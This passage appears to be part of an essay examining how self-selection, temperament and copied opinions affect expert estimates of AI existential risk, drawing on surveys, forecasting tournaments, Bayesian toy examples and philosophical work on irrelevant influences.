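People who think the risk from AI is negligible have little reason to build careers around preventing it, and organisers have little reason to invite them to a meeting of people who have. This selection on belief would raise the summit attendees' risk estimates even if they had the same personalities as other researchers.

The selection doesn't have to be strong. In the 2024 survey of researchers, about 49% put the risk below 10%, 25% put it between 10% and 25%, and 26% put it at 25% or higher. Suppose a summit drew its attendees from these researchers, and the middle group was twice as likely to attend as the lowest group, and the highest group four times as likely. About half the attendees would then put the risk at 25% or higher, which would reproduce the real summit's median. This could happen without anyone changing their mind or being anxious.

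The filter is probably much stronger than that, since a researcher who puts the risk at 1% almost never becomes a leader in preventing it. It is a little surprising that the summit's median was not higher.

Beliefs about timing probably also affect who becomes an AI safety advocate. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2090 can reasonably leave the problem to others, and someone worried mainly about current harms is more likely to join the AI-ethics community. At the summit, people who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation between expected date and risk was weak (*r* = −0.25).

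One critic thought the summit's poll results reflected social pressure as well as selection. He said the organisers invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, recommended memos by its central figures, and then polled the guests. The results therefore seemed to show agreement among leaders of the whole field, when he guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk. An organiser accepted that attendees shared an outlook but doubted that the memos had much influence, since many people had probably answered the questionnaire before reading them. If so, selection affected the results more than social pressure at the event did, although attendees had had years to influence each other beforehand.

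### Who replies and who builds AI

Recruiting by publication record avoids this filter but adds another, non-response. Nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 did not respond, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its future. If researchers who put the risk of disaster at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as the rest, their true share of published researchers would be 34% instead of 51%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 26%, so even then the concern would not be a fringe opinion. A commenter on AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results thought a twofold or threefold effect implausible.

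Grace and colleagues looked for this bias in 2023 by comparing the response rates of different groups of researchers. Such checks are useful but inconclusive, because a survey team can look up where non-respondents work but not how worried they were.

Selection can also lower the estimates. A student who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone may decide not to help build it, while one who expects it to cure diseases has a good reason to apply for a doctorate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. A Pew Research Center poll is consistent with this. Portfolio reports that 56% of American AI experts in 2025 expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults.

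The Pew figures can't show whether experts were already optimistic about AI when they entered the field or became optimistic later, perhaps because they learned more about what AI can do or because they earn their living from it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask new university students about AI before they choose a speciality and see which of them go into machine learning, much as Jackson's team did with young Germans and the army.

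Optimism about the field's potential can also raise or lower a group's risk estimates. People who think AI will become extremely powerful are more likely to take the safety camp's scenario seriously, because AI would have to be powerful to disempower people. If machine-learning departments attract them, the departments will contain more people who take the scenario seriously, but fewer if they attract people who think powerful AI will be good for the world. Many researchers seem to hold both views. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

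The surveys also miss some of the people whose opinions matter most. AI Impacts thinks it probably undercounts researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues it draws its list from. It is hard to guess whether this raises or lowers the risk estimates, because these companies employ both safety teams and people with a large financial stake in rapid progress.

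Published researchers who see a serious risk do not all side with the safety camp. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. In the University College London survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with a median risk estimate of 10%, because researchers can believe there is a real chance of catastrophe and still worry more about other problems.

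### When human-level AI will arrive

Groups recruited in different ways also disagree about dates for advanced AI, but the wording of the question can matter more than who is asked. The median summit attendee gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Researchers in the 2024 survey gave 2042 as the equivalent date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098.

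These two questions sound nearly equivalent, since an occupation is made up of tasks, yet the answers were 56 years apart. The gap between the summit attendees and the researchers was nine years on the question about tasks and 65 on the one about occupations. Depending on which comparison a journalist chose, the safety camp could be made to look slightly ahead of mainstream opinion or wildly out of step with it. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, found that reports had quoted the earlier dates, from the question about tasks, far more often than those for occupations. It combined the two sets of forecasts.

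A third group gave dates between these. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it arrives this century. The definition required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

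Predicted dates are easier to test than estimates of extinction risk, because forecasts about progress can be checked along the way. So far, people who expected fast progress have been more accurate. In one round, the panel's median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The participants in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' dates less, but a weaker reason to distrust their low estimate of extinction risk, because someone can underestimate how quickly AI learns to program and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

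### Eight weeks of argument

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people concerned about AI risk and sceptics disagree only because they have never heard each other's best arguments. It used an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, and chose 22 participants for their opposing views. The eleven sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The eleven concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work that also paid for the project, and by other effective altruists.

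Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued in writing and on video calls, and forecast the probability that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics finished at 0.12%, almost where they had started, so the final estimates differed by a factor of more than 160.

The Institute also asked participants to find questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point. Asking the same 22 people again after the Hugging Face attack and the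 other events of 2026 would be an easy way to test that estimate.

The researchers suspected that the disagreement came from a deep difference in worldview. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that people adapt, and that anyone predicting extinction has to meet a heavy burden of proof. The concerned participants thought that sharing the planet with more intelligent agents would be dangerous by default, and wanted proof that it was safe. The researchers did not think that misunderstanding explained the disagreement, since participants engaged seriously and could describe the other side's arguments. The groups' expectations for the next few years also did not differ much.

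This difference could come from training rather than temperament, so it is not clear evidence that people's outlooks determine their conclusions before they consider the evidence. Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or so, where betting on the status quo usually does well. Such contests select people who distrust dramatic predictions. Their past scores don't show whether that habit is right for forecasting the effects of an unprecedented technology or useless for it.

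The lack of movement is also less surprising because the Institute recruited people from opposite ends of the debate, many of whom had thought about the subject for years. Undecided people might have changed their estimates much more in eight weeks.

The two sides were closer than in their headline estimates when the Institute asked about the next thousand years and counted a huge fall in population or very low wellbeing as well as extinction. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing such harm at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. They therefore disagree partly about how soon things could go badly and whether the result would be extinction or something less final.

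### Familiarity with the arguments

Many in the safety camp explain scepticism more simply, by saying that most AI researchers have never studied the arguments. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 people with postgraduate training, published papers or work experience in machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a Cambridge AI safety fellowship in which he was also taking part.

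He asked participants how well they knew several concepts from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Some 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's summary gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which doesn't match his detailed results.)

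Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concluded that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. He also found that respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want it soon, while those who saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent preferred to wait.

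But concern could equally well cause familiarity. Researchers who already suspect that AI is dangerous have a reason to read about instrumental convergence, while someone who finds the first article silly has no reason to read another. Philip Trammell described this filter. A third factor, such as having friends in effective altruism, could also cause both.

Field's recruitment may also have created much of the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks. That correlation was −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation. His percentages imply that about 86 people stated their occupation and that only eight of them were safety researchers. Those eight were far less likely to think the risks overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. If they also rated their knowledge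 of instrumental convergence two points higher than the others did, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.3, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.19, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

Field did include one experiment that could show whether familiarity causes concern. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages, including a summary of alignment fears by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that avoided the subject of existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages did not differ clearly in their effects. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the comparison could reliably have detected only a very large effect. The result is some evidence that a few paragraphs will not convert sceptics, and the New York students who read a short case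 for AI safety were not much persuaded either. A course lasting months might do more, but testing that would require assigning researchers to one at random, because volunteers would already be interested.

Support for safety research is much broader than familiarity with it. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought such risks were overstated. In 2016, AI Impacts found that 47% of researchers wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) put the figure at 68%, and in the 2024 survey 72% wanted more safety research. The 2021 paper described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, trustworthy and obedient to their operators' intentions. Few engineers would object to that, so agreeing with it is weak evidence that someone accepts the camp's central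 belief.

### How far the safety camp agrees

People in the safety camp disagree on several important questions, which one might not expect if they had joined because of a shared temperament or strong social pressure. In 2024 Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts about how advanced AI might arrive and what could go wrong. Many of them held the traditional view that the main danger is a misaligned AI taking over, but he met more opposition to it than he had expected. They also disagreed about whether human-level AI would come from improved versions of existing language models or need a new breakthrough. Several criticised their own movement for faults such as being insular and relying too much on abstract arguments. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how common each opinion is, but they do show that a person can doubt much of the standard story and remain a respected member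 of the field.

Risk estimates from the summit were similarly scattered, with the middle half running from 14% to 50% and the whole range from 5% to 95%. Attendees leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, the concern on which the field was founded, mostly because of those who expected human-level AI after 2032. They agreed much more about the danger that a small group of people might use AI to seize power permanently. Of the 59 attendees, 43 wanted to devote more effort to preventing it.

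Earlier surveys had also found differences between organisations. In *existential risk from ai survey results*, which covers 44 people, staff of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave much higher estimates than the other respondents. Even among safety advocates, the average estimate therefore depends on which organisations a survey includes.

Estimates by people who work or worked at the leading AI companies also vary a good deal, partly because they come with different conditions. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several from September 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

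These people chose to speak publicly, so their views don't show what their colleagues think on average. Irving's estimate came from a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that safety teams were overrepresented. Palisade acknowledged all of this. It had published 12 of its 22 interviews.

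By November, some prominent members of the AI safety community had become much more alarmed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expected AI to start improving itself explosively in 2027, and Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, saw a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the field as a small world but suggests that most of its members still expect such extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months. The most influential new evidence was a report by METR, a research non-profit, which concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Members were therefore responding to new evidence, but most of them had to trust METR's conclusion because Anthropic had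 redacted the most important data.

However, every summit attendee whose answers the organisers published put the risk at 5% or more, whereas at least half of the published researchers in 2023 put it at 5% or less. People in the safety camp disagree widely about how large the danger is, but they don't think it is small. This is the pattern to expect if people join because they already believe in the danger and then judge its size for themselves.

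## How much a self-selected group's agreement should count

Suppose 1,000 students attend a lecture arguing that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Everyone who accepts the claim joins a new society, which admits only believers. Ines, who missed the lecture, gives the claim a 10% chance of being true. She then hears that every member of the society believes it and wonders how far to raise her estimate.

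A tenth of the students are cautious, and cautious students accept warnings more readily than others do, whether or not the warnings are true:

| | Chance of accepting the claim if it is true | Chance of accepting it if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious students | 80% | 60% |
| Other students | 40% | 10% |

These percentages are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. In this example, cautious students are bad at telling true warnings from false ones, which is roughly what critics suspect of the AI safety camp.

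To find out how much a piece of evidence should move her, Ines divides its probability if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. The result is the likelihood ratio, and she multiplies her odds by it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. A ratio of 9 would bring Ines to even odds, or 50%, and a ratio of 1 would leave her at 10%.

### A society of believers

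Because the society turned away everyone who didn't believe the claim, all its members would believe it whether or not it were true. Their agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and Ines should stay at 10% however many members she meets. Nor should she change her estimate after meeting members of an accelerationist club that admits only students who reject the claim.

Ines would learn much more from the whole audience. If the claim is true, the share of students who accept it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 44%. If it is false, the share is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 15%. The society would therefore have about 440 members if the claim is true and 150 if it is false, so she could tell which by counting them.

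But the count helps only if she knows how many people heard the lecture. A society of 440 could be 44% of an audience of 1,000 or 15% of an audience of about 2,900. Outsiders who watch a movement grow usually don't know the size of the audience, because they see the people who joined and not the people who listened and went home. AI Impacts' surveys of published researchers come closer to covering the whole audience than a poll of summit attendees does. But Field's results suggest that many researchers have never heard the main arguments, so their doubts don't all come from hearing those arguments and finding them unconvincing.

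The ratio of 1 also applies only to the belief people need in order to join. Members may still disagree about when the catastrophe will come or what will cause it, and if most of them converge on an answer, the entry rule can't fully explain why. For example, most attendees at the 2026 summit wanted more work on preventing a small group from seizing power with AI. They didn't have to hold that view to attend, so their agreement could carry some information, unless they had picked up the view from one another.

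Ines could also check what share of the members are cautious. If the claim is true, 80 of the 440 members are cautious, or 18%. If it is false, 60 of the 150 are, or 40%. Cautious students are overrepresented in both cases, so finding a larger share of them in the society than in the audience doesn't show that the claim is false. But a share near 40% would suggest a false alarm, while a share near 18% would suggest a real danger.

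By the same reasoning, the calmness of the young men in the 2018 survey of effective altruists counts in the safety camp's favour if anxiety makes people quicker to accept warnings about AI. It counts only slightly, because the evidence for that link is weak and many effective altruists don't work on AI.

### Asking one student at a time

Ines can avoid the society's filter by choosing a student from the audience before she knows what the student thinks. The likelihood ratio then depends on the student's temperament as well as the answer:

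| Ines asks | Ratio if the student accepts the claim | Ratio if the student rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| A cautious student | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| A student of the other kind | 4.00 | 0.67 |
| Any student, without knowing which kind | 2.93 | 0.66 |

Learning that a cautious student believes the claim raises an observer's estimate that it is true from 10% to only 13%, while learning that a less cautious student believes it raises the estimate to 31%. But a cautious student's rejection is stronger evidence against the claim than a less cautious student's, just as a friend who worries about everything is especially reassuring when she isn't worried.

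An outsider who knows that a camp attracts cautious people should therefore give each member's opinion less weight, but not ignore it. Someone who discounts the safety camp should also discount doubts from people who rarely take warnings seriously. The students who aren't cautious miss a true danger 60% of the time, as often as the cautious students accept a false one.

### A hundred cautious students

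Imagine now that the lecturer had invited only cautious students, 100 of them, and that 80 accepted the claim. Selection on traits has gone as far as it can, since everyone in the room has the trait that makes people accept warnings too easily. Each acceptance has a ratio of 0.8/0.6 and each rejection a ratio of 0.2/0.4. If the students made up their minds independently, Ines can multiply the ratios:

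(0.8/0.6)⁸⁰ × (0.2/0.4)²⁰ ≈ 9,400.

That raises Ines's confidence in the claim from 10% to 99.9%. If she had started at 0.1%, she would be at about 90%. Selection on traits therefore doesn't destroy the evidence, because a hundred independent people are enough to distinguish the 80 acceptances she expected if the claim was true from the 60 she expected if it was false.

Because she allows for the students' temperament, she can't simply go with the majority. If 70 of the 100 had accepted the claim, the ratio would have been about 0.5, so she should have become slightly less confident in it. She would have needed at least 71 acceptances to become more confident. The calculation depends heavily on the 20 students who actually said no, and a society of believers would have kept them out.

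This example is unrealistic because Ines knows exactly how often cautious people accept true and false warnings, and because the students don't influence each other.

Suppose she isn't sure of the rates and thinks there is an even chance that cautious students accept 80% of such warnings whether or not they are true. If they do, 80 acceptances would be just as likely for a false claim as for a true one. Her likelihood ratio falls from 9,400 to about 2, and her estimate rises only to 18%. If she puts that chance at 10% instead, the ratio is just under 10. Asking more students doesn't help, because even if a million cautious students accepted the claim at a rate of 80%, she would be just as unsure whether they would accept a false one as often.

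Nobody knows these rates for advanced AI, and there is no set of past AI catastrophes and false alarms to estimate them from. This is a better reason to distrust a large, worried group than its members' tendency to worry.

### When people copy each other

Correlated opinions do similar damage. If one student's view tends to match another's for reasons unrelated to the truth, the second student adds less than the first did. Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent opinions:

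effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of people and *r* is the average correlation between any two of them.

The formula comes from comparing how much two averages vary by chance. The average of *m* independent answers has a variance of σ²/*m*, where σ² is the variance of a single answer. If the answers correlate at *r*, the average of *n* of them has a variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent answers whose average would vary as much as that of the *n* correlated ones.

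The *r* in the formula should include only the correlation that remains after accounting for whether the claim is true. When people all report a fire because they saw it, their agreement is good evidence. Correlation is a problem when they would all have reported a fire even if there were none, because they had heard the same rumour.

With 100 students and an *r* of 0.1, about 9 independent opinions remain. As an approximation, Ines can treat the 80% acceptance rate as if it came from 9 people instead of 100:

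| Correlation (*r*) | Effective number of opinions | Approximate likelihood ratio | Ines's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9,400 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 2.3 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1.3 | 13% |

A correlation of 0.1 matters little between two people, but it adds up across the 4,950 pairs that 100 students form. Recruiting more students hardly helps, because the effective number of independent students can never exceed 1/*r*. With an *r* of 0.1, even a thousand students count as fewer than ten independent ones.

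It doesn't take much copying to reach that level. Suppose a cautious student writes an influential essay about the lecture, and each of the others has a 32% chance of repeating her verdict instead of forming one. Any two of them then have a 10% chance of both repeating it, which makes the correlation 0.1. The approximation overstates the evidence here. If the essayist accepted the claim, copying raises the expected acceptance rate to 86% if the claim is true and 73% if it is false. A result of 80% falls about halfway between, and an exact calculation gives a ratio of only 1.25. So 80 acceptances from 100 students can be slightly weaker evidence than the opinion of one cautious student whom Ines picks at random.

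Members of both AI camps have many chances to copy opinions. Rationalists have read the same essays by Yudkowsky, and accelerationists the same manifesto by Andreessen. When a report by METR alarmed many safety advocates, most of them had to trust its conclusions, so their alarm was closer to one new opinion than to dozens. The report could still be right, but an outsider should examine it closely and give less weight to how many people it alarmed.

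Correlation weakens the evidence from a mixed audience less than the evidence from a uniform one, because the two possible acceptance rates are further apart. If 440 of the 1,000 students at the original lecture accept the claim and their opinions correlate at 0.1, Ines has only about 10 effective opinions, but the ratio is still about 11 and her estimate rises to about 55%. A mixed audience therefore gives her stronger evidence than a uniform one, even when the members of each audience talk among themselves.

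### Beliefs with irrelevant causes

Ines has been judging other people's opinions. The members of the society have to decide what to do when they learn that their own temperament helped convince them, which is harder. Philosophers call this kind of influence irrelevant. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) defines it as something that has influenced a person's belief but doesn't bear on whether the belief is true.

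Some causes of a belief are also reasons to hold it. White (2010) begins *You just believe that because* with his belief that his friend Tom has a baby boy. He believes it because he remembers that the child is called Owen, usually a boy's name. That memory both explains his belief and supports it. "You only believe AI is dangerous because you're anxious" is different, because being anxious is not a reason to think AI is dangerous.

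The standard example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while Harvard students tended to reject it. The distinction is between statements that are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") and statements whose truth depends on how the world is. Both groups knew the same arguments, so Cohen suspected that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and this disturbed him.

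White thinks that such discoveries give little reason for doubt on their own, and that Cohen should be troubled instead that intelligent people disagree with him. To test this, White imagines that Harvard has no graduate students, but that Cohen has good reason to think any it had would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should still worry, but argues that the worry is still about disagreement, because it comes from what those students would have thought.

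Vavova disagrees. If an evil dictator had brainwashed everybody into the same belief, nobody would dissent, yet anyone who learned of the brainwashing would have reason to doubt the belief. She treats both disagreement and irrelevant influences as evidence that a person has made an error. A cautious member of the society could therefore have reason for doubt even if every student in the room had agreed with her.

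In Vavova's main example, volunteers in an experiment watch a video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. One volunteer finds the data overwhelming evidence that they do, and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then write to say that half the volunteers saw videos with hidden images that biased them towards one reading of the data, and that they can't reveal which volunteers these were. She can't reasonably reply that pet therapy works and she believes it works, so she must have seen a video without the images, because that reply relies on the judgment she now has reason to doubt.

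Vavova concludes that people should adjust their confidence to the extent that they have good *independent* reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. People don't need independent proof that they are reliable before they may believe anything. White had objected that requiring such proof leads to general scepticism, since nobody can set aside all of their beliefs at once. Vavova's principle avoids this problem because it requires people to adjust their confidence only when they have evidence of error.

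Cohen regarded the two universities as equally good places to learn philosophy. If there is a fact about the distinction, students at one of them must have gone wrong, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard, so he should lose confidence. But suppose he knew that Harvard's leading philosopher won students over with his charisma, while Oxford's was a bore. He could then reasonably trust his own training more, because charisma has nothing to do with whether the distinction is sound.

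Safety advocates and accelerationists can put themselves in Cohen's place. If caution and boldness largely decide who accepts the case for AI risk, and neither temperament has a better record with warnings of this kind, then one group is misjudging the case and neither can assume it is the other, so both should become less confident. If cautious people turned out to have the better record on earlier technologies, safety advocates would need to lower their confidence less and accelerationists more.

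For now, this principle gives individual members a fairly mild reason to doubt their views. Studies of the public suggest that neuroticism accounts for about 2% of the variation in negative attitudes to AI, so a safety advocate who learns that she is more anxious than average has learned little about why she holds her view. The possibility that she adopted it from her friends gives her more reason to doubt it.

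### Three replies to the suspicion

Defenders of a self-selected group can correctly answer that the origin of a belief doesn't refute it. Someone who panics at every alarm may run out of a building that really is on fire. A likelihood ratio of 1 means the society's agreement isn't evidence for or against the claim, so Ines's estimate stays at 10% instead of falling towards zero.

Ronald Dworkin took this reply much further. According to Vavova, he thought that someone with good reasons for a belief can treat the upbringing that led to it as "a piece of luck". She thinks this goes too far. A person who learns that a hypnotist made him believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt it, even though facts about hypnotists are not evidence about Maine. She is right about such cases, and it is hard to see why a strong temperament should be treated differently if it has the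 same effect as the hypnotist.

Another reply is that the trait might help people see the truth. A cautious person may read a safety report more closely or think longer about what could go wrong. Suppose one number in the example changes, so that cautious students accept the claim 80% of the time if it is true but only 10% of the time if it is false. A cautious believer then has a ratio of 8, twice that of other believers, and Ines should be glad that the society attracts cautious students. Critics who call safety advocates natural worriers usually assume, without evidence, that worriers raise more false alarms but don't notice more real dangers.

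Sceptics are self-selected too. Someone who distrusts every dramatic prediction will stop reading about AI risk after the first article, and someone who loves building things may prefer friends who share his hopes. An argument that uses traits to explain away the safety camp's beliefs therefore applies to the accelerationists' beliefs too. Anyone who uses it against only one camp needs a reason to think that selection affected that camp more.

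Some philosophers worry less about this because they accept permissivism, the view that the same evidence can allow more than one rational response. On that view, Cohen and his Harvard rivals might both have been reasonable, and so might the two AI camps. Vavova answers that people can still break their own standards, for instance through wishful thinking, and that an irrelevant influence can be a sign that they have. Permissivism also doesn't help Ines much, because she wants to know whether a catastrophe is likely, and both camps could be reasonable without both being right about that.

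White has also compared forming a belief through irrelevant causes to swallowing a pill that randomly makes a person believe a claim or its opposite. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, finds the comparison misleading, because a belief from a pill would be unconnected to a person's other beliefs, while political and religious beliefs have many influences and connect to much else that a person thinks. That seems true of beliefs about AI. Someone's view of extinction risk is connected to her views on markets, governments and the pace of technology, and she can check it against them. But the same temperament may have shaped those views too, in which case finding that they agree will reassure her more than it should.

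### Judging the arguments directly

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, has said that very high estimates of AI risk make him uneasy partly because of selection effects, in the arguments as well as the people. Those who fear AI have spent years looking for reasons to fear it and passing on the best ones. Far fewer people have put comparable effort into the case against, so newcomers encounter a lopsided set of arguments.

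A newcomer who judges every argument correctly can still go wrong in this way. Suppose there are ten equally strong arguments on each side, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for each argument that AI is dangerous and 1/1.5 for each argument that it isn't, so that all twenty together cancel out. If worried researchers have found eight of their ten and sceptics have found only two of theirs, anyone who reads everything in print will arrive at a combined ratio of 1.5⁶, or about 11. Ines would go from 10% to over 55%.

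Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that people can judge the arguments directly. A critic can point to any false premise or invalid step in the case for AI risk, and if there are none, the motives of the people who came up with it don't matter. On this view, speculation about who believes a claim, and why, distracts from finding out whether it is true.

Bensinger's reply is strongest when an argument is easy to check. A reader can verify a short proof without knowing the mathematician's temperament. If Ines read the lecture and could confirm each step herself, she would not need the society's opinion, and adding it to her own would count the same argument twice.

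Much of the case for AI risk is harder to check than that, because it depends on judgments such as how likely a very capable system is to seek power. When Ines finds a premise like that plausible, her reaction partly reflects what she is like. To an outside observer, if she is cautious, her being convinced has the same ratio of 1.33 as any other cautious student's who heard the lecture.

Training in argument doesn't reliably remove this problem. De Cruz describes experiments in which Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers moral dilemmas about a runaway trolley. In one, a person could save five people by pushing a man off a footbridge, and in another by flipping a switch that diverted the trolley towards someone else. Philosophers who saw the footbridge case first were less likely to endorse a well-known moral principle afterwards, even when the experimenters had encouraged them to reflect.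 If the order of two cases can sway experts about a principle most of them had presumably known for years, temperament could plausibly sway people weighing an unfamiliar argument about AI.

Careful reading also doesn't reveal arguments that nobody has written down, so Bensinger's reply doesn't fully answer Sempere's point. But that point is a reason to look for the missing objections, and it gets weaker each time a serious search finds none. Selection can also remove arguments for danger. Someone who thought of an unusually easy way to build a catastrophic AI would have good reason not to publish it, so the published case for danger might be weaker than the full one.

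The two positions are compatible if people apply them to different parts of the case. Ines can check the steps that can be checked, and treat agreement about the rest, including her own, as the opinions of people with particular temperaments and friends.

### Philosophers of religion

Philosophers have had the same argument about a real group, philosophers of religion. De Cruz notes that theists are far more common in this group than in other branches of philosophy. When an earlier survey of hers showed a theist majority, philosophers debated online whether atheists in the field should become less confident and whether outsiders should defer to the experts. According to *Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey* (exapologist, 2012), the main reply was that self-selection, motivated reasoning and confirmation bias might explain the majority. People who already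 believe in God have more reason to spend a career on arguments about him.

De Cruz later asked philosophers of religion about their beliefs and how these had changed. She recruited them through a mailing list and philosophy blogs, so they had selected themselves into both the field and the survey. *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?* (Rasmussen 2022) quotes her finding that seventeen respondents (12.2%) had gone from religious belief to non-belief, often after meeting philosophical objections to theism as undergraduates. Thirteen (9.4%) had gone from atheism or agnosticism to belief.

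These figures support the suspicion of self-selection. The percentages imply about 139 respondents, so nearly four in five had apparently stayed on the side where they began. The changes of mind resulted in a net loss of four believers, so they can't have produced the theist majority. Most of that majority must have believed before they studied the arguments. Their agreement is little better as evidence for God than the students' society's agreement is as evidence about AI.

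The seventeen who lost their faith and the thirteen who gained one are more informative, because something changed their minds. The larger number of people who lost their faith may not mean that philosophy favours atheism. Rasmussen points out that most respondents were theists, so more people had a faith to lose. If over 57% of the respondents began as believers, the non-believers were more likely to switch. If two thirds began as believers, for example, about 18% of them lost their faith, while about 28% of the non-believers gained one.

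That doesn't show that the arguments favour theism either. A philosopher who comes to believe in God has a new reason to work on religion, while one who stops believing may move to another subject and never see the survey. With only 30 changes of mind in total, missing a few people who lost their faith could reverse the comparison.

De Cruz also cites studies in which theists rated arguments for God's existence more favourably and atheists did the same for arguments against it. This could be bias, or people may have ended up on the side whose arguments they found better. She thinks that irrelevant influences definitely affect philosophers of religion and, more tentatively, that this should worry them. She expects her survey to understate the influences, because people don't notice all of them and like to think of themselves as rational.

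A survey could easily put De Cruz's question about changes of mind to both AI camps by asking current and former safety advocates and accelerationists what they thought before they encountered the arguments. Ines would learn more from how many people started on each side and how many switched in each direction than from how many agree now.
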